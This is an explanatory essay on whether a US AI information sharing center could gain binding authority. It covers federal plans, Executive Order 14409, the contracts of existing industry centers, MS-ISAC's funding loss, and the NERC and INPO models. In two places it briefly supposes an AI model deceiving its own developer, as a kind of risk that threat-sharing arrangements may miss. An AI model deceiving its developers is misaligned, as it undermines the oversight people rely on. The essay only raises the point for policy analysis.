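# Could an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center Hold Real Authority?

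## What an information sharing center is, and the plans for one for AI

An Information Sharing and Analysis Center, or ISAC, is an organization that companies in one industry use to warn each other about threats, mostly cyberattacks. It is usually a private nonprofit. Banks, hospitals, water utilities, airlines and carmakers each have one. In July 2025 the US government announced a plan for another, to cover artificial intelligence. An ordinary ISAC has very little power over its members. It is an open question whether one for AI could have more, and who could give it that power.

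Competitors have good reason to share information about attacks. Suppose a clerk at a bank opens an invoice with malicious code inside. The bank's security team sends the center the sender's address, a digital fingerprint of the file and a note on what the code did. Analysts at the center check the report, typically remove the bank's name, and send the rest to every other member, whose mail filters can then block the same invoice. These reports are useful because attackers reuse their tools, since building new ones takes time and money, and an attack on one bank may be tried on others. The first bank loses little by sharing the details, since being the only bank to recognize a bad invoice doesn't win customers, and it may later benefit from another member's report.

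The arrangement's weakness is that every member would rather receive information than give it. A company that reports a break-in risks embarrassment, lawsuits and questions from regulators, and it gets nothing back for that report. Keeping names out of the warnings reduces these risks, as does the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share cyber threat information. The reporter Eric Geller wrote in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law* (2026) that infrastructure associations want Congress to renew the act for ten years.

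ISACs originated in Presidential Decision Directive 63, which President Bill Clinton signed on May 22, 1998. It asked each critical infrastructure sector (the industries a country cannot do without, such as power, water and finance) to set up its own organization for sharing information about threats and weaknesses, but it did not require any company to join. The first centers opened in 1999. Later presidents replaced the directive, but the centers remained. Their umbrella group, the National Council of ISACs, has about 25 members, in fields as varied as electricity, real estate and space. More exist outside the council, and Europe, Japan, India and Australia have their own centers.

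### Five grades of authority

"Authority" can mean the right to call a meeting or the right to shut down a factory. We can divide it into five powers, each stronger than the last.

1. **To convene and advise.** In July 2026 the water utilities' center posted *CISA and International Partners Publish Guidance on Establishing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* (2026), a summary of government advice on handling reports of software flaws. A utility that reads it can follow the advice or delete the email.
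2. **To enforce membership rules by contract.** A center can expel a member that leaks a warning meant for members only. The member loses its access, and it can escape the rule altogether by quitting.
3. **To compel reports.** An airline whose plane has an accident in the United States must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately, whether it wants to or not.
4. **To set binding standards and inspect.** The Food and Drug Administration writes manufacturing rules for drugmakers and sends inspectors into their plants.
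5. **To order action or punish.** The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, keeps a list of software flaws that attackers are already exploiting. Its directive 22-01 required federal civilian agencies to fix each listed flaw by a due date, according to the agency notices in Cal Poly's *US CERT Current Activity* (2026).

Authority is binding from the third grade up, where a member must comply even if it would rather leave. This doesn't depend on how strict the rules are. A center's contract may be stricter than a reporting law, but members can avoid the contract's rules by resigning from the center, which they can't do with a law.

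One body can also hold different grades over different organizations. CISA, for example, could order a federal agency to patch a listed flaw, but it only "strongly urges" every other organization to do the same, in the words of notices that Cal Poly reposts. It therefore holds the fifth grade over agencies and the first over companies. The White House chose CISA's parent department to lead the AI center, but the center could not simply borrow CISA's power to give orders, because CISA does not have that power over private companies.

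### From a suggestion in 2018 to a federal plan

The idea of an ISAC for AI dates back to at least 2018, when Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a long report on how criminals and states might abuse the technology. They observed that companies already exchange news of cyberattacks through ISACs, and suggested a similar arrangement for some AI research results. Developers would share these results only with organizations that met conditions such as good information security. The proposal reaches the second grade because it sets conditions for membership. Members would have exchanged research that was risky to publish, rather than warnings about attacks.

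In May 2024, a bipartisan group of four US senators, including Majority Leader Chuck Schumer, published a roadmap for AI legislation. They encouraged Senate committees to consider whether the country needed an ISAC for AI, to serve as a point of contact between AI companies and the federal government and help monitor AI risks. This was a very mild proposal, and a point of contact would have only the first grade of authority.

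CISA asked AI companies for information without waiting for a new body. Its January 2025 playbook sets out voluntary processes for sharing information about AI security threats through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, the agency's existing group for work with industry (CISA, 2025).

The AI center became federal policy on July 23, 2025, when the White House published America's AI Action Plan. Homeland Security was to establish it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models, and the Office of the National Cyber Director in the White House. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the center's job is to "promote" the exchange of "AI-security threat information" among companies in the country's critical infrastructure sectors.

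The word "promote" creates no duty to report and sets no standard to meet. "AI-security threat information" is also narrower than the AI risks that the senators had in mind the year before. The phrase easily covers thieves who steal a model and criminals who use one to write malware, but it applies much less clearly to a model that deceives its own developer when no attacker is involved. Because the plan covers the critical infrastructure sectors, the center would serve power companies and hospitals as well as the companies that make the models.

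An AI ISAC would be the first for a technology instead of an infrastructure sector, as Cybersecurity Dive points out. AI is not officially a critical infrastructure sector. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes a new report that, in August 2026, was still calling on the government to make it one, with CISA as its lead agency. Most US centers grew out of sectors that the government had already recognized and assigned to an agency, but an AI center would start without that recognition or a lead agency.

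IT-ISAC, the center for information technology companies, replied to the plan with *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*, which argues for using the existing centers rather than creating a new one. The strength of this objection depends on whether AI threats are really a new kind of threat. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in Barack Obama's White House, left that question open a year later in the trade outlet CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats*. He said that perhaps "phishing is still phishing" even when an AI tool writes the emails, or perhaps there is something fundamentally different about it. If phishing is still phishing, a bank can keep reporting to the banks' center, and a new body would mostly add paperwork. The case for a separate center is strongest for a flaw in a model that banks, hospitals and utilities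 all use, because no single sector's center is the obvious place to report it.

### A private body with the same name

The Action Plan called its planned center the "AI-ISAC". On October 22, 2025, a private organization announced itself under the same name, so the two are easy to confuse.

The private body's press release, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025), places its headquarters with the International Association of Certified ISAOs, in the Center for Space Education at NASA's Kennedy Space Center in Florida. (An ISAO is an information sharing and analysis organization, a looser category for groups that need not belong to an infrastructure sector.) Its executive director, Peter Miller, spoke of uniting government, industry and research. The launch was a free ninety-minute webinar with two former Homeland Security officials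 as speakers. The release cites no federal mandate and names no member company or supporting agency. A body of this kind can advise whoever signs up and hold members to whatever contract they sign, which gives it the first grade and possibly the second. A frontier lab, meaning a developer of the most capable general-purpose models such as OpenAI or Anthropic, can ignore it.

Federal officials had still not decided on a plan for their own center by February 3, 2026, when Nick Andersen, then in charge of cybersecurity at CISA, spoke at a summit of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association. "It's a pre-decisional memo right now that's working its way through," he told reporters, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials circulate a pre-decisional memo before anyone has made the decision, and agencies can generally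 withhold such memos from public records requests. Andersen said the memo contained a couple of options, which he did not describe, and that he knew of no timeline.

He did describe a worry about duplication. CyberScoop reported in *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* that he hoped to avoid a government center that ran parallel to industry's own efforts. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he also feared that companies unhappy with the federal center would later build "a separate, parallel group". Both worries make sense for a body that has to attract its members, since an agency that could compel reports would have much less reason to care whether industry liked the design.

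Without seeing the memo, nobody outside the government can say for certain which grade of authority it would confer. The upper limit is fairly clear, though, because an agency needs a statute, not just a memo, to create a legal duty for private companies. Andersen talked about fostering information sharing and getting the relationship right, but not about asking Congress for new powers.

The agency was also poorly equipped to build a center. CISA had lost many of its staff and had not replaced the chief AI officer who left in 2025, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). When Anthropic first gave government agencies access to Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, CISA was not among them. An industry source told Axios that the cuts had made it harder for companies to know whom to share threat intelligence with, a problem that information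 sharing centers are meant to solve.

### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Donald Trump then signed Executive Order 14409, two weeks after postponing it over concerns that it could stifle innovation, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention an ISAC, but it includes two other arrangements between AI companies and the government.

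One is an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse". Section 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary thirty days to form it, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, and "in voluntary collaboration with the AI industry" and infrastructure operators. Its job is to coordinate the search for flaws in ordinary software, confirm that they are real, and help decide which to fix first. AI tools now find many of these flaws, but the clearinghouse does not collect reports about AI systems that fail, leak or misbehave, so it is no substitute for an AI center, however well it works.

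The other arrangement covers new models before their release. Under Section 3, the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability in cyberattack and defense. The agencies had sixty days to design a voluntary framework with developers. Under it, a developer could ask whether its model counts, give the government access for up to thirty days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early. The thirty days come before the release to those partners, not the public release. The framework's confidentiality and nondisclosure terms require the government to protect the developer's property while the government has the model, and the developer only has to keep to what it has chosen to offer.

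Section 3(c) of Trump's order also rules out reading Section 3 as authority for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits what officials can do under Section 3 but does not bind Congress or a later president. Both arrangements still stay at the first grade. The order's only binding instruments are the directives in Section 2(c), which apply to the federal government's own civilian systems.

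The White House launched the clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, on July 14, 2026, twelve days past the deadline. The White House (2026) announced that it would bring coordination "at a speed and scale never seen before" while using "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which means that Gold Eagle came with no new authority. It coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). CyberScoop reported that Treasury manages it, although SC Media wrote that the administration had not said who would run it from day to day.

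A clearinghouse like this is needed. In 2021 attackers exploited a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into many commercial products, and CISA and the private sector spent months finding and repairing the affected software. AI tools now find flaws far faster than people used to. But within weeks of the clearinghouse's launch, CISA issued an August 14 fact sheet that recast it as a layer for sorting reports and removing duplicates, which the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) called a substantial scaling back. The sorted reports go into VINCE, an existing platform on which CISA helps software makers and the people who find flaws work out a repair, according to GovCIO Media's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. The clearinghouse does not replace the older disclosure programs, according to the legal briefing *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*. Experts told Geller, for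 *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), that the government's promises were overblown, though they thought the program could help organizations decide what to patch first. A software company that disagrees with the priorities remains free to ignore them.

### No federal center by December 2026

As of early December 2026, there is no sign that a federal AI center is operating. The government has not announced a launch since Andersen described his memo in February, and the center remains a proposal sixteen months after the Action Plan.

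The parallel group that Andersen wanted to avoid has started to form. In August the Open Secure AI Alliance, an industry group that includes the chipmaker Nvidia, announced plans for a Shared AI Findings Exchange. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) describes the exchange as a way to share intelligence about threats from AI agents. Its members would be volunteers, like those of the private AI-ISAC.

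The government has also turned its attention to other efforts. Six AI companies signed the White House accord, which contains voluntary safety commitments, on September 29, and in October the administration set up an AI task force under Jay Clayton. Geller reported in *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) that CISA is not part of the task force. Experts told him that without CISA, the group could have trouble working with infrastructure operators, the companies that the Action Plan's center was supposed to warn.

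## How ordinary centers are run and what they can require of members

No federal AI center is running yet, but several existing centers publish the contracts that their members sign. They include FS-ISAC for finance, Health-ISAC for health care, IT-ISAC for information technology, and MS-ISAC (the Multi-State center) for state and local governments. Companies fund the first three. The federal government subsidized MS-ISAC until September 30, 2025, and the center's experience since then is relevant to any AI center that would depend on a federal department.

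### Who runs the centers and who pays

FS-ISAC opened in 1999 and has nearly 7,000 member institutions in more than 70 jurisdictions, according to a directory entry from the ISAO Standards Organization. It is a nonprofit in the tax category for business leagues and chambers of commerce. Its revenue rose from $4.1 million in 2011 to $50.9 million in 2024, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Fs Isac Inc*. Almost 98% of the 2024 total came from the center's services, and none came from contributions. The center did not pay its ten board members.

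Banks, insurers, exchanges and payment companies can join FS-ISAC, which sets their fees by industry and size. Members that pay more get more accounts on the platform that carries the center's alerts, from four in the lowest of the seven tiers to an unlimited number in the highest.

Financial regulators, however, may not use the members' channels. FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* make an exception only for authorized staff who need the information, for example to protect their own agency's systems. Central banks and supervisors have a separate forum, probably because a bank will say less about its own break-in if its supervisor is listening. An AI center with the authority to punish its members would itself be their supervisor, so they might tell it less.

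Health-ISAC is also a nonprofit, and the private sector alone leads and pays for it, according to *H-ISAC Frequently Asked Questions*. An applicant must be an organization that the US health privacy law covers, or a contractor to one. Annual fees rise in nine tiers, from $2,400 for an organization with revenue below $100 million to $95,000 for one with $100 billion or more. Every tier gets the same benefits. The top fee is less than a dollar per million dollars of revenue, so it would be negligible for the largest members. Health-ISAC's members account for 49% of the world's hospital revenue, according to a Health-ISAC brochure (2025).

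IT-ISAC is a Virginia nonstock corporation, so it has no shareholders. Under its *Membership Agreement*, a company applies for one of three levels of membership, at $3,000, $8,000 or $25,000 a year, and its representative can be elected to the board. Software makers and online service providers qualify, and the board can admit any other firm it thinks appropriate. A frontier lab could therefore apply to join.

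MS-ISAC is a division of the Center for Internet Security, a Maryland nonprofit, and not a separate legal entity, according to MS-ISAC's *Membership Agreement* (2026). State agencies, cities, public schools, public utilities and tribal governments can join. A majority of its executive committee can amend its charter, though an interim board of members is now reviewing MS-ISAC's governance, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Charter*.

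### What a member promises

A company that joins IT-ISAC promises to support the center's purposes, take part in good faith, pay its dues and protect confidential information. It does not have to report anything, because nothing in IT-ISAC's agreement "obligates any Member or IT-ISAC to disclose or receive any Information". On the application form, the company acknowledges a commitment to good security practices, including sharing threat information, but the form sets no minimum number of reports and no deadline for filing them.

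The finance and health centers are no stricter. Submissions to FS-ISAC are voluntary. Health-ISAC's *Membership Terms & Conditions* require members to stay in "good standing", which means paying the annual fee, complying with the terms and following the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of rules for passing information on. A hospital chain could therefore stay in good standing without filing any reports.

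A member that does report keeps much of the control over what happens to the report. IT-ISAC treats every submission as anonymous unless the sender chooses otherwise. The sender can also restrict a submission to the center's own trend analysis, so other members never see the original. FS-ISAC shares a member's information with government partners only with that member's explicit permission, and even then it does not name the member.

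The Traffic Light Protocol controls what readers may do with a report. The sender picks one of four colors. FS-ISAC defines them as follows:

| Color | Who may receive the information |
|---|---|
| Red | Only the audience that the sender specifies |
| Amber | Staff in the recipient's own organization who need it, and service providers with a contractual duty to keep it confidential |
| Green | Peers, service providers under contract, and trusted partners in government and critical infrastructure, but not through public channels |
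| White (now usually "clear") | Anyone |

If the bank that received the malicious invoice marks its report amber, another bank can load the file's fingerprint into its mail filter and give it to the contractor that runs the filter. The second bank cannot forward the report to a friend at a hospital, even if the same invoice is on its way there. FS-ISAC treats a report without a color as amber.

This hospital problem would be worse for an AI center. The White House wants AI threat information shared across all the critical infrastructure sectors, but under the default color at the banks' center, a bank that receives a report cannot share it outside the bank. An AI center would need either a less restrictive default or staff who rewrite reports so that they can be shared more widely.

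### What happens to a member that breaks the rules

IT-ISAC suspends a member whose dues are more than thirty days late and can expel one for a material breach of the agreement. If a company breaks FS-ISAC's antitrust rules, for example by discussing prices, the board can end its membership and keep its remaining fees. Health-ISAC can expel a member without a refund for violating its code of conduct.

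A center could also sue a member, but it could recover little. IT-ISAC's agreement limits damages to one year's dues, or two years' dues for a breach of confidentiality, so it could recover at most $50,000 from a top-tier member that leaked another company's secrets. Health-ISAC's limit is one year's fees, which are at most $95,000, the fee for a company with revenue of at least $100 billion. Expulsion is either center's heaviest sanction.

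Members of both centers can also leave at any time by giving written notice, although they don't get their dues back. Their duty to keep information confidential can outlast their membership. A company that quits FS-ISAC still may not share the red and amber reports it received there, and IT-ISAC's confidentiality rules last for two years after a member receives the information.

### Why members read more than they report

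An example with invented figures shows why a center that relies on goodwill gets fewer reports than its members would like. Suppose ten banks each suffer one new kind of attack a year. When a bank reports an attack, the other nine can block it, which saves each of them $10,000. Filing the report costs the attacked bank $30,000 in staff hours, lawyers' time and the risk that the news gets out.

If all ten banks report, each gains $90,000 from reading the others' reports and spends $30,000 on filing its own, so it comes out $60,000 ahead. But a bank that stays silent while the other nine report keeps the full $90,000. Economists call this free riding. Staying silent saves a bank $30,000 whatever the others do, and if all ten banks work this out, nobody reports and nobody gains anything.

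Anonymity and legal protection make reports cheaper to file, but if the cost of a report falls from $30,000 to $5,000, a bank still saves $5,000 by staying silent. It will report out of self-interest only if it gets something for reporting or loses something for staying silent.

FS-ISAC offers a small reward of this kind. Its regional committees, which set the official threat level for the industry, choose their members partly by how much each candidate shares. The center does not count news from the public internet as a submission unless the member can connect it to something that happened at its own firm, probably because some members have padded their numbers.

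FS-ISAC has a formal category for institutions that only receive information. American community banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only critical warnings, and they don't use the members' platforms. Even among full members, use may be limited. The ISAO Standards Organization entry lists a little over 15,000 users for the nearly 7,000 institutions, or about two people each.

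### Why expulsion is a weak threat against a large member

In theory, expelling members that don't report could solve the free-rider problem. In the example, a bank that had to report or leave would rather spend $30,000 than lose $90,000 worth of warnings. The finance, health and technology centers don't use expulsion this way, and it would be hard to do because a center often can't tell whether a silent member is hiding an attack or had none to report.

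The threat of expulsion does not work against a member that contributes more than it receives. Suppose attackers try their new tricks on one large bank first, so that it has six reports to file each year while the other nine banks have one each. The large bank gains $90,000 from reading the others' reports and spends $180,000 on filing its own. Expelling it would save it $90,000 a year and cost each of the other banks $60,000 a year in lost warnings.

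Centers might also lose income from dues. One member in Health-ISAC's top tier pays about as much as forty in the bottom tier, so a center that depends on dues has a second reason to keep its largest members happy.

An expelled company might not lose all the information, either. According to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*, MS-ISAC releases public versions of its analysis about two weeks after members get it, and its security advisories usually within 72 hours. Two weeks is a long time during an attack, and the public versions leave out restricted details, but a company with a large security team can probably manage without those details.

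A frontier lab would be in the large bank's position. It would often be the first to see a new kind of attack on its own models, while the hospitals and power companies in an AI center would mostly read others' reports. A center that expelled OpenAI for refusing to report would lose its best source on OpenAI's models.

### What happened when MS-ISAC lost its federal money

Cybersecurity Dive reported on October 1 that MS-ISAC had entered 2025 with a $48.5 million annual funding agreement with the Department of Homeland Security and no reason to think it was at risk. In February the Trump administration took back about $1 million, which effectively closed a subgroup for election security. In March it revoked another $10 million for work it called redundant, and the Center for Internet Security began spending $1 million a month of its own to fill the gap. In August the administration barred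 state and local governments from using a federal cybersecurity grant to pay for membership. The rest of the agreement expired on September 30.

The center then had to charge for what most members had been getting free. The lowest fee is $1,495 a year, for members with budgets under $25 million.

On the day its federal funding ended, MS-ISAC had 18,574 members, including all 56 states and territories. By mid-June 2026 it had 5,618, a fall of about 70%, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026). Only 21 states and two territories remained, about the same number as in February, when Route Fifty's *‘It’s not over’* (2026) counted 24 that had paid or were about to. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, and nearly 500 local bodies there lost access. Kentucky said it left because membership "did not represent an effective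 return on investment".

The two thirds of members that didn't pay may still have valued the service. Many local governments have only one employee for all of their computer security, and a town that can't afford $1,495 may still need the warnings. John Gilligan, who runs the Center for Internet Security, called keeping almost half of the states a "huge success" given how little notice they had.

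Price isn't the only obstacle to membership. Texas bought a statewide membership that lets more than 6,000 public bodies use MS-ISAC's services free through November 2026, according to Government Technology's *Texas Purchases Statewide MS-ISAC Membership Under New Model*. Yet in June, the fifteen states with such memberships had together added only 2,895 organizations. Even if all of them were in Texas, more than half of the Texan bodies eligible to join free had not joined.

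The losses also provide some evidence about which members supply the information. MS-ISAC collects much of its data automatically, from about 400,000 protected devices and nearly 1,100 sensors that watch networks for intruders. Cybersecurity Dive reported that these sources had dipped only slightly, although 70% of the members had left. The obvious explanation is that most of the departed members had supplied little data. Governments with sensors may also have had the strongest reason to stay, or some departed members' equipment may still have been running under old contracts.

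The Center for Internet Security's *Impact of Federal Funding Cuts to the Value of MS-ISAC CTI* calls the cuts' effect on the Center's threat intelligence "minimal overall and in some aspects actually positive". The Center was trying to sell memberships at the time, so the sensor counts are better evidence than its verdict. Sensors also avoid part of the free-rider problem, because a member agrees once to install one and then doesn't have to decide whether to report each attack. They suit attacks that leave traces on a network, but would not detect that a lab's own model had deceived its developers.

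Some federal money may be coming back indirectly, through cybersecurity grants. StateScoop reported that the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which handles the grants, confirmed in mid-2026 that they could not pay for a membership that bundles many services. But the MS-ISAC's parent, the Center for Internet Security, has announced in *Federal Cybersecurity Grant Funding Available for MS-ISAC Membership and Services* that the grants can now go toward membership, which would reverse that position. A draft bill from Senator Mark Warner would oblige the government to pay for the center again.

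The parent organization also started a pilot with OpenAI in September 2026 to see whether AI tools can help state and local governments find and fix security weaknesses (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Center for Internet Security launches AI cyber defense pilot*).

A center can outlive its federal funding, as MS-ISAC did. But MS-ISAC lost that funding after 21 years because an administration thought its work redundant. An AI center that Homeland Security founded and paid for would face the same risk, and IT-ISAC has already argued that existing centers can do the job. Dues from the labs would be steadier, but they would make the center depend on companies it might need to confront.

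### The grades of authority they hold

All four centers hold the first grade of authority, to convene and advise. They also hold the second, because they can enforce contract rules, mostly about secrecy, conduct and dues. None can compel a report, inspect a member or order it to fix anything. The electricity center belongs to an organization that does have stronger powers, because it enforces reliability standards for the power grid.

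The centers could ask for more than they do. Health-ISAC can change its terms on 60 days' notice, so it could add a duty to report every serious attack. The example of the ten banks suggests that many ordinary members would accept such a duty rather than lose the warnings. A large member that objected could resign before the 60 days were up and lose no more than the rest of its annual fee.

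## Industry bodies that can compel their members: electricity, nuclear power and securities

Electric utilities, nuclear operators and stockbrokers in the United States cannot leave their industry bodies as easily as a bank can resign from an information sharing center whose rules it dislikes. Those bodies are the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). All three are private nonprofits funded mostly by their industries, as many ordinary centers are. NERC and FINRA get their power over members from acts of Congress. INPO has no such law and relies on an insurer and a government regulator.

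### How the grid's voluntary rules became binding

NERC began as a voluntary body in 1968, three years after a blackout cut off power to about 30 million people in the northeastern United States and Ontario. It wrote rules for keeping the grid stable, and utilities promised to follow them. On August 14, 2003, power lines in Ohio sagged into overgrown trees, and the failure spread until some 50 million people had no electricity. American and Canadian investigators found that companies had broken several of NERC's rules, but NERC had no power to fine them.

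Congress changed this in 2005 by adding section 215 to the Federal Power Act. The section lets the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certify one organization to write and enforce reliability standards for the grid. FERC chose NERC, and the first standards, many of which had been voluntary rules, became binding in June 2007.

Engineers from the industry draft each standard, and utilities, large customers and other groups vote on it. NERC then submits it to FERC, which can approve it or return it for more work. FERC cannot rewrite the text, so the industry chooses most of the wording, but FERC can order NERC to produce a standard on a particular subject, even one the industry would rather avoid.

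The standards apply to the companies that own, operate or use the high-voltage grid. A utility can free itself from them only by selling the equipment. Federal law allows a standard to address a cyberattack that might set off cascading failures, but not to require a company to build new power lines or power plants, according to the definitions in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations.

NERC leaves most compliance checks to six regional organizations. ReliabilityFirst, which covers the Great Lakes and mid-Atlantic states, relies on audits, spot checks, investigations and self-certifications, in which a utility attests to its own compliance, according to its *More about Compliance Monitoring*. Under one of NERC's cybersecurity standards, a utility must notify CISA and the Electricity Information Sharing and Analysis Center (E-ISAC) within one hour of determining that an attacker has compromised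 certain important systems. NERC can also issue alerts that utilities must answer.

A fine can exceed $1.5 million per violation per day, but actual fines are usually far below what that limit would allow. Florida Power & Light agreed to pay $25 million in 2009 over a 2008 blackout. In 2019 NERC fined a company $10 million for 127 violations of its cybersecurity standards. NERC withheld the company's name, but news reports identified it as Duke Energy, which took in about $24 billion a year at the time. The fine equaled less than four hours of that revenue. Most violations are minor and end with a repair and no fine.

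A large utility could easily afford such fines, but even after paying, it must still correct the violation, and the daily penalties can keep adding up until it does. By contrast, a member of the technology center can break its contract with few consequences.

### The wall between the E-ISAC and NERC's auditors

The E-ISAC dates from 1999 and is part of NERC, so a utility that reports a break-in to the center is telling staff of the organization that can fine it. To address this, NERC has a code of conduct that prohibits the center's staff from sharing information about potential violations, and its rules prohibit compliance staff from seeking such information from the center, as NERC told Utility Dive. The two groups of staff are separate, with a firewall between their computer networks. NERC describes the center on its website as "organizationally isolated" from enforcement.

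Suppose hackers get into a utility through the account of a contractor who left months ago, which a NERC standard required the utility to have closed. If the utility reports both the break-in and its own lapse to the E-ISAC, the center's analysts can warn other utilities to look for forgotten accounts, but they cannot tell the auditors what the utility reported. An auditor who finds the same account during an ordinary audit can still open a case against the utility.

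Utilities may still hesitate to rely on this promise. In a report quoted by Utility Dive, a commission described the structure of the sector's information sharing as a possible hindrance to reducing risk and "an obstacle without an obvious solution". The commission did not recommend moving the center out of NERC, because the center would probably lose funding and relationships. The amount of information lost under this arrangement is hard to estimate, because nobody can count the reports that utilities decided not to make.

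In January 2020, FERC found that NERC still qualified for its role but told it to supply more information about the E-ISAC and change some of its rules on the center. NERC responded in part with its *Performance Assessment Compliance Filing*. The use of the center's information in writing standards was a sensitive point, and NERC assured FERC that this did not breach utilities' confidentiality, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Clarifies Information Sharing, APBs in Compliance Filing*.

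That use of the information seems reasonable. If six utilities report break-ins through forgotten accounts, the people who write the standards ought to know that the current rule isn't working. But a utility's confidential report may then help produce a new obligation for the whole industry, including that utility. An AI center inside a standard-setting body would have the same problem, and separating the center from the auditors would not remove it.

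### Nuclear inspectors without a statute

Utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979 in response to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania that March. A presidential commission had told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. No law requires a utility to join, and INPO cannot fine a member or shut down a reactor, yet every American utility with an operating nuclear plant became a member.

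INPO's main tool is the plant evaluation, which it carries out roughly every two years. Its teams, which include experienced people from other utilities, watch operators and maintenance workers do their jobs and read the records. The field notes from one 1985 evaluation start with a performance objective, then give the team's finding and a recommendation. One finding was that managers and supervisors weren't doing enough to monitor and coach their staff, and INPO recommended that they watch the work more often.

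The team presents its results to the utility's top executives at an exit meeting. INPO also grades the plant's overall performance, and in the 1980s the grades ran from 1 (best) to 5. The political scientist Joseph Rees described in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how INPO showed these grades to the industry's assembled chief executives, so those with bad plants had to face peers who knew their grades.

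Rees argued that the embarrassment worked because the other utility executives had a stake in the bad plant. After Three Mile Island, they believed that another serious accident anywhere could end nuclear power nationwide. A well-run utility could lose its investment because of a badly run one in another state. Its chief executive therefore had a reason to put pressure on the worst operator, which he could identify from INPO's grades.

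Insurance adds some financial pressure. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, requires their owners to insure against damage to the plant. It increased the required amount in a 1987 rule, according to the NRC's *Environmental Assessment and Finding of No Significant Impact* (1988). Many owners buy this cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer that utilities own. As a condition of its policy, the insurer asked at least one utility to have INPO send it every evaluation report. A utility that left INPO would have had no new reports to provide, which could have jeopardized its insurance and therefore its compliance with the NRC's rule.

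### Peach Bottom, 1984 to 1988

That utility was Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO spent three years trying to get it to improve. Zack Pate, INPO's president, described this history in a confidential letter of January 11, 1988, to a committee of the company's board. The company's president forwarded the letter to the NRC (Austin, 1988).

In December 1984, INPO's evaluators found that performance at Peach Bottom was declining and told the company's chief executive and chief operating officer. They returned a year later, sooner than normal. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low", and INPO gave the plant a rating of 5. He found the company's managers so defensive at the exit meeting that he sent a special letter about it. INPO made a follow-up visit in April 1986, and Pate met privately with the two executives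 that month after operators mishandled a control rod, one of the devices that regulate the nuclear reaction.

In June 1986 the NRC also faulted the plant, imposing a $200,000 penalty for repeated errors by licensed operators, whose attitude it described as generally complacent. INPO evaluated the plant again that October and gave it a slightly better grade, 4.

On March 31, 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's inspectors hadn't uncovered this. The NRC learned of it from General Electric engineers whom Philadelphia Electric had hired in late 1986 to make the control room more professional. The engineers first complained to the company's managers, who didn't fix the problem, and then went to the NRC.

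In interviews with the company, staff described operators sleeping, playing video games on the control room's computers and holding rubber band fights. One witness said that everyone in the control room had once been asleep at the same time. When Pate asked to see the interview records in December 1987, the company's chief operating officer resisted. Pate insisted that a safety organization had an "inherent right" to the facts, and after a long telephone call the officer agreed to let one INPO manager read them at company headquarters.

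By then Pate had bypassed the executives. In August 1987 he told a committee of the board that the company's basic approach to running nuclear plants had not changed and probably would not. In September INPO evaluated the plant and returned its rating to 5. At an exit meeting in October, according to Pate, the chief executive asked why INPO was telling him about all these problems when the company had just reorganized.

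Pate's January letter called the operators' behavior "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and blamed the company's senior management. He also asked the chief executive to give copies to the insurer and the plant's co-owners, and to let the heads of the NRC read it. The company would have found it difficult to refuse INPO's request because its board already had a copy.

Austin sent the letter to the NRC on January 29, saying that it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned five days later, according to TMIA (2019), an advocacy group that monitors nuclear plants in Pennsylvania. In *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, Stello (1988) laid out possible penalties for the company and individual operators. The NRC (1988) confirmed that the company's $1.25 million penalty was the largest ever for a utility licensee. Joseph Paquette, the new chairman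 and chief executive, spoke for the company when the NRC met to discuss restarting the plant.

INPO deserves some credit for this outcome. Its inspectors identified weak supervision more than two years before the shutdown, and in his letter Pate held senior executives responsible when the company was still mostly disciplining people at the plant. But INPO's private warnings did not change the company's behavior, and the plant's grade was rising in the months before the NRC closed it. The NRC's order gave the company a reason to listen that INPO could not. Rees also considered the NRC's background presence essential to INPO's influence.

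### What critics say about INPO

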